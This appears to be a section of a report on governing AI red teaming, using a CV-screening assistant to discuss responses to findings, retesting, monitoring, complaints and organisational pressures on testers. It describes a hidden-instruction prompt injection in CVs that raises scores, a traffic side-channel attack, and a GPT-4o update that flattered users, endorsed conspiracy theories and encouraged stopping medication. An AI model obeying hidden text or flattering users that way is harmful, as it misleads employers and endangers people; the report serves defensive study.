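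### Choosing a response

Each finding needs a named owner who can change the faulty part, and a deadline. The owner has five main options:

| Response | Hidden instruction | Gap between names |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Remove text that a human reader could not see before the model scores the CV | Remove names before scoring |
| Restrict | Send CVs with hidden text to a recruiter | Stop using the score to decide who advances |
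| Monitor | Count CVs with hidden text each week | Compare selection rates after each vacancy |
| Withdraw | Switch off the ranking | Switch off the ranking |
| Accept | Tolerate a few successes until a set date | Take legal advice first, because the gap may be unlawful |

The employer can combine these responses. It might stop using the scores today, repair the assistant over the next month and monitor it afterwards. Monitoring alone is a weak response to a known fault, because applicants keep losing interviews in the meantime.

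Some faults are easier to contain than to repair. When most of the risk comes from what an agent can do, OWASP recommends reducing its autonomy or access to tools rather than concentrating on the technical flaw. It also lists transferring the risk as an option. This usually means insurance, which would compensate the employer but not the rejected applicants.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can also create a new problem. Removing hidden text could delete part of an honest CV that the extractor has misread. The experiments on hiring showed that removing names may not close the gap.

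### Who may accept the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after repairs. The product owner, the manager responsible for the assistant, should not be the only person who accepts it. That manager benefits from an early launch and has to explain any delay, while rejected applicants bear most of the harm. The product owner may also be unable to judge whether a gap is lawful or whether an intruder could get from the assistant to payroll.

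OWASP recommends that system owners help define acceptable risk, but that a release committee approve high-risk agents. A senior governance board decides which kinds of use to allow and what protections they need. Its members include the heads of security and compliance, a lawyer, a privacy officer, someone who understands the system's effects on people, and a product leader or operations chief to represent the business.

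The people making the decision also need accurate information about repairs. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reports a survey of 450 security professionals. In the survey, 57% of top executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of the practitioners who do the work. An executive who relies on a summary might accept a risk because they believe a repair is nearly finished.

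At the employer in the example, the manager from outside recruitment who can stop the launch should sign any acceptance of remaining risk, after hearing from the recruiter and the person who ran the tests. The record should describe the risk, who it could harm and why the employer accepts it. It should also set an expiry date, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one.

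### Testing a repair

The team should repeat the original test and then try new variations, because a fix may block only the exact attack in the report. To compare the results fairly, it needs to keep the goal, the number of attempts and the judging the same, given the problems described in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If the hidden instruction now fails in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

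A fix for the gap between names is harder to confirm. Suppose the team removes names from the text the model scores, but the email address still shows the applicant's name. In a retest with 500 new CVs, 16 advance only under name A and 11 only under name B. McNemar's statistic is (16 − 11)² ÷ 27 ≈ 0.9, well below the 3.84 needed for significance, so a busy team might mark the finding as fixed even though the model can still see the name.

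That would be premature. The measured gap has fallen from 3.6 points to 1, but the new figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the true gap could still be 3. Chance could also explain the whole improvement. A test with about 2,000 CVs would cut the margin to roughly 1 point. The team should decide before the retest how large a gap it could tolerate and how certain it needs to be.

OWASP's scoring gives full credit only for protections that the organisation has validated under realistic conditions. Full credit lowers the score by no more than a third, which would reduce the 7.1 in the earlier example to 4.7. OWASP calls this limit provisional, and no data yet support the exact figure.

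### How often organisations repair AI flaws

The best available repair rates come from Cobalt's penetration tests of more than 2,700 organisations. In 2025, customers had fixed 21% of serious findings in generative AI systems, compared with 69% of serious findings overall (SC Media, *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting*, 2025). *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (Cobalt, 2026) reports that the AI rate rose to 38.4% in 2026 but was still the lowest for any type of system. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%.

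The median time to repair a serious AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt says this is because customers fixed the easy problems first and have now reached harder ones, which is plausible. But a median repair time usually leaves out findings that nobody has fixed, so it is a poor measure of how long a typical flaw stays open. Cobalt also sells the testing it recommends as a remedy, although a separate institute analysed the data.

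Cobalt's chief technology officer blames the low rate largely on faults in the models, which customers often cannot fix. Similarly, the employer can change its text extractor right away but has to wait for the developer to change the model.

In ordinary software, whether a flaw gets fixed depends heavily on who controls the code. *SoK* (2026), a review of the use of language models to find software flaws, reports that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws sent to them in bulk. In one programme, they fixed 506 of 2,118. Fix rates for bulk reports were already low before language models. By contrast, three companies repaired their own code at many times their earlier rate.

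Developers may also disagree about whether a flaw needs fixing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes another way to extract information from encrypted chatbot traffic. The researchers told 28 AI providers about it in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft had added defences. Other providers declined to act, and several never answered repeated messages.

There seem to be no comparable repair rates for fairness findings, and no figures for how often repaired AI flaws return after an update. The employer should therefore keep every test that has revealed a fault and run it again whenever the assistant changes.

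### Changes that call for a new test

OWASP recommends a new assessment after a significant change to the system, when new kinds of attack or regulatory guidance appear, and at regular intervals. For the CV-screening assistant, the triggers would include:

- **A new model version.** The team repeats the tests for both security and fairness, because either result could change.
- **A new tool.** If the assistant gains the power to message applicants, the team tests whether a hidden instruction can make it send something.
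- **A new group of users.** Before the employer recruits in another country, the team tests CVs in the local language with local names and qualifications.
- **New scoring instructions.** One added sentence about "continuous experience" could disadvantage parents.

The developer may update the model without telling the employer. The employer can check for this by scoring the same 50 invented CVs every week and investigating if the scores change more than usual.

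### Monitoring and complaints

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, divide monitoring into six categories. The second column applies them to the assistant:

| Category | What the employer could check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the 50 invented CVs still get similar scores |
| Operations | Whether every CV reaches the model before the closing date |
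| Human factors | How often recruiters open CVs below the top ten |
| Security | How many CVs contain hidden text, and whether it raised their scores |
| Compliance | Whether the employer deletes CVs when it promised to |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether other employers using the same model reject the same people |

The employer could not check the last of these on its own. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and describes problems more than it prescribes solutions. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. Some did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw, or "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The employer can at least make that plan in advance by deciding which results will pause the ranking and who can pause it.

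Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fault was widespread and easy to joke about, so complaints spread quickly on social media. A fault that affects a small group may never attract that kind of attention.

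They propose that organisations collect individual reports about a system, look for patterns and decide beforehand which patterns will lead to action. Bug bounties usually deal with reports one at a time. Suppose 20 applicants complain that the assistant rejected them unfairly, and 12 of them trained abroad, though only a fifth of all applicants did. If all applicants were equally likely to complain, 12 or more of the 20 complaints would come from that group about once in 10,000 times. This pattern would justify checking the filter and running a paired test, but it would not prove bias, because people who trained abroad may have other reasons to complain more often.

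Applicants need an easy way to complain, and the form should not require them to know that an AI system caused the problem. A person should read each complaint and be able to send a rejected CV to a recruiter. The employer should add confirmed faults to the same queue as the red team's findings.

Some faults also affect people outside the organisation. FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. This would cover part of the proposed disclosure coordination centre's role. The form has only six compulsory questions, and people can download their report without sending it. It does not file reports with regulators, so an employer legally required to report an incident would have to do so separately. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured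 whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

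## Pressures that weaken these teams

A red team with skilled people and good methods can still find little if managers discourage it from looking. *Organization Matters* gives the most detailed account of how this happens. For the paper, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. They included testers and engineers at technology companies, two testers at outsourcing firms, a product manager, an outside crisis management expert and five university researchers. The interviews covered daily work, relations with colleagues, and what employers did about testers' mental health.

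### Findings that arrive too late

Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release. By then, fixing a fault in the basic design may mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch date, so the people responsible for the launch have a reason to hope the red team finds nothing.

Two participants described managers who acted on that hope. One said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. The other had tested weather-forecasting software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the AI system, and produced false reports of disasters. The testers had made these reports entertaining, and managers at first thought they might help promote the product on social media, but later furiously ordered the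 testers to stop. The fault lay in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

The first of these participants described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. The gap in seniority is probably worse than the gap in numbers, because a junior tester who reports a design fault is telling senior colleagues that they made a mistake. Being outnumbered may not matter much, since a red team has to find only one way in. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

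Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, while the design can still change. Work on fairness may already be moving that way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, teams often looked for bias only after someone outside had complained, while in recent ones many teams consider it when they first define the problem.

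That change in practice does not show that earlier testing finds more faults. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, and nobody seems to have compared early red teaming with late. A company with many products could choose at random which ones to test early, then count the serious faults that remain at release.

As a cheaper precaution, the employer in the example could write down, before the final test of the CV-screening assistant, which results would delay the launch. A manager would then find it harder to break that written rule than to hint that the launch should go ahead anyway.

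### Testing to the regulator's minimum

Some companies test just enough to avoid punishment, a pattern that Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". One participant wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of the four to five thousand banned terms on a list. Government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion had compiled the list. At a social media company, four testers each covered part of a keyword list, and their discussions never went beyond it. A tester at an online retailer said that regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety.

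Teams can easily check outputs against a list of banned words, but much harm involves none of those words. The CV-screening assistant could give mothers lower scores and still write polite summaries.

A narrow test can also look productive. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, AI attackers succeeded more often when their instructions named one very specific harm than when they were moderately specific. A team that reported only how many attacks succeeded could seem thorough while leaving most kinds of harm untested.

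At least one organisation in the Chinese study did more than the minimum. It was developing an AI therapy product and arranged for a counsellor to follow up with testers who showed signs of distress.

The proposed remedy is support from senior managers and clear principles for weighing ethics against business. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is too general to test easily. It would be easier to record how many confirmed complaints concern harms missing from the list. If many do, the list is too short, even if the regulator approves of it.

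### Testers who know the system too well

Working closely with developers can narrow a red team's search. One participant said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults along the same lines, where the model is already defended. Another said that his manager told the team not to use any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky, since customers in Cobalt's penetration tests had fixed fewer than half of the serious flaws found in generative AI systems.

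The remedy for late testing makes this problem worse, because testers who join a project early will also absorb the developers' assumptions. A sensible compromise would be to involve some testers from the start and bring in others, who have never seen the design, before release. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest involving people from outside the organisation and using lists of known risks to find gaps in a team's search, but they did not test either idea.

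Participants also seldom consulted the people who would use the product. When the researchers asked participants whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers such as teenagers, people who believe things easily, or the company's own shoppers. One outsourced tester was an exception. His company recruited unusually aggressive users to join its attacks. It also surveyed users and concluded that older people who had received false information through the technology were unlikely to trust it again.

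For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate the collections of prompts that red teams use. They found that the practitioners' way of thinking about risk similarly led them to overlook who would use a model and in what setting.

Subject experts cannot always fill this gap. The company with the therapy product had asked psychologists for advice, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system gave them a standard psychological questionnaire. The company shortened the questionnaires because users became impatient. The psychologists may still have had a point, since a shorter questionnaire can be less accurate, but they had misjudged how users would react. An experienced recruiter could likewise misjudge job seekers, for example by assuming that they all upload typed documents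 when some photograph a printed CV.

### How far 17 interviews can be trusted

Ren and colleagues had a small sample of 17 participants. Fifteen were men, nobody was older than 35, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers found people through social networks and then asked them to recommend others, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences.

Much of the most striking evidence also came from a few participants. Both people who said managers wanted the blue team to win were outsourced testers, and one of them described the project with 17 senior engineers. Employees may face different pressures, and the managers might have described these events differently. The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it cannot show how often.

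In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave lower priority to responsible-AI work, which includes fairness, privacy and safety, than to other AI development. Practitioners said deadlines left time only for superficial checks, and some feared their work was becoming box-ticking. The problem is not limited to China, since only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. However, most of the studies relied on interviews, and employees in almost any department will say they need more time and money, so these accounts may overstate the problem.

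### Who the testers report to

An organisation can protect a red team from a manager with a deadline by having the team report to someone else. Two reorganisations in 2026 show that both moving the team and leaving it under that manager have drawbacks.

OpenAI's head of safety left in July, and the company put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the departure as the latest of many. A single executive can give safety staff early access to new models and settle disputes quickly. But that executive has to answer for both the safety finding and the research deadline when the two conflict.

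The advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech reports in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into its global affairs department. The move puts the team further from the researchers whose work it examines. The group says there are fears that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Because the global affairs department handles Google's relations with the outside world, it may also care a great deal about how a finding makes the company look.

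Both teams do much more than red teaming, and it is too early to judge either change. There seem to be no controlled comparisons of reporting lines. The companies could provide some evidence by publishing how often safety findings delayed releases before and after each change.

At a small employer, the people testing the CV-screening assistant should report their findings to the manager who can stop the launch, and they should have the right to see that manager without going through the head of recruitment.

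### Fairness work that nobody rewards

Many people do fairness work on top of their paid jobs. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 40% of respondents volunteered their time for responsible-AI projects. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) found that people in several roles went beyond their job descriptions to help colleagues from different professions work together. It also cites research in which colleagues came to see designers who raised fairness problems as obstacles.

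Ethics work may burden some team members more than others. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams treated ethics as a low-status chore and often gave it to women. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experiences of AI bias, argues that the emotional fatigue from this work is often worse for people from marginalised groups, partly because others expect them to watch for problems.

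Conditions have improved in some companies. Deng and colleagues found more specialised jobs in this field since 2023, and some employees' performance targets now include the quality of their documentation. But the review found that responsible-AI teams were still short of staff, and that some people avoided the work because other projects offered more resources. Most of the engineers interviewed for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), who build recommendation systems at large technology companies, found it somewhat stressful to fit fairness into their daily work, but also thought it important. One called it "tiring but really rewarding".

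The obvious remedy is to give people protected time for this work and count it in their appraisals. An invitation alone may not be enough. In a series of workshops reported in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 14 people, mostly content moderators and others who review online material, commented on ideas for improving their jobs. One said they would be less likely to attend even a useful career event because it would take time from the production hours their employer measured. The researchers then added regular paid time to their recommendation.

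Nobody seems to have tested whether protected time leads a team to find or fix more faults, but it would be cheap to try. For example, if a recruiter spends one day a month testing the CV-screening assistant, the employer should give that recruiter fewer vacancies to fill.

### Harm to the testers

Some red teamers spend their working hours getting a model to produce violent, sexual or racist material, and have to think like the people who would want it. One tester told Zhang and colleagues about reading white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language. Improving at the job could make testers feel worse about themselves, because success meant making a model produce something vile.

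There is little good evidence on how common this is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* noted in 2024 that there was little research on the psychological effects of red teaming. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people in 2023, but only nine did any red teaming. Across the group, people who worked longer without a break from such material tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in uninterrupted hours could account for about 18% of the variation in sleep, though other working conditions may explain some of this link. Red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such material, about half as much as most of the others.

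Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that role-playing an attacker can harm testers even when they know the victim is a machine. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. Some signs remained when she communicated only by text. This is evidence of stress during the experiment, but showing lasting harm would require a longer study.

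The paper borrows its remedies from people in other jobs:

| Profession | What it shares with red teaming | What testers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a harmful character | A routine for stepping out of the role, then a talk with colleagues about how it felt |
| Therapists and social workers | Facing a supply of harm that never ends | A mixture of different assignments |
| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing scenes | A personal list of early signs of stress, and less exposure when they appear |
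| Content moderators | Reviewing disturbing material again and again | Paid supporters who have done the same work |

Nobody seems to have tested these measures on AI red teamers. The closest evidence comes from a study of content moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite. Moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employers offered mental health services, but using the services made no significant difference. The most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to use the services, so this result does not prove that the services failed.

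Support also has to reach the people who need it. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional help, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One of their interviewees said the wellbeing sessions were closed to staff from outside suppliers. In the Chinese study, most companies offered no formal support, and testers relied on one another or kept quiet. Moderators have avoided counsellors because they feared the counsellors would report to their employer, so the service should be confidential and separate from management.

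Rotation can also fail when some workers move off unpleasant work and leave others to do it. One woman told Ren and colleagues that men on her team who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography had moved to other work or left. She said managers thought women were more stable and less likely to quit, and women gradually took over all of this testing. This is one person's account. An employer can easily avoid the problem by rotating everyone on a fixed schedule and letting anyone refuse a task without giving a reason.

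Automation could spare people some of this work. One tester found prepared prompts reassuring because someone else had thought of them. But Pendse and colleagues warn that if software handles the common cases, people may be left with the most extreme ones. Testing the CV-screening assistant should rarely involve violent material, so the greater risk is to people testing for prejudice against their own group. The South Korean students found such testing distressing.

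### Cuts to responsible-AI teams

In early 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team as part of cuts that affected 10,000 employees, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and said it was increasing its overall investment in the field. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, reports that Microsoft explained the cut by saying product teams now had people accountable for this work. An executive had earlier told the team that its work was "evolving" in that direction, according to Paul in *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*.

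The reason is plausible, but testers inside a product team share its deadline, and the Chinese study shows what can happen as a result. Microsoft kept some central testing, and its AI red team went on to examine dozens more products.

Other companies made similar cuts. Twitter cut its ethical AI team shortly before Elon Musk's first mass layoffs, according to Fortune (2023). Google told the magazine that reports of cutbacks in its ethics work were inaccurate. Meta dissolved its responsible-AI team in 2023 and moved some of its members to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the company would "continue to prioritize and invest in" safe and responsible AI, according to TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*. More recently, Meta cut risk staff on the grounds that software could do much of the reviewing.

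Sometimes a company and the press disagree about whether a team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

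A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, or keep the team and give it nothing to do, so a team's existence is poor evidence of how much of this work gets done. More useful evidence would be how many people spend most of their time on the work, how many serious faults they find, and how many of those the company fixes. None of the companies' public explanations for these cuts included such figures.

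A legal duty may protect the work better than a company's promise, because the company cannot abolish the duty in a reorganisation. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite existing or expected laws when they ask for staff and money. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, which the reviewers link to the strength of privacy law. This suggests that law can direct practitioners' attention, but it doesn't show that law reduces harm.
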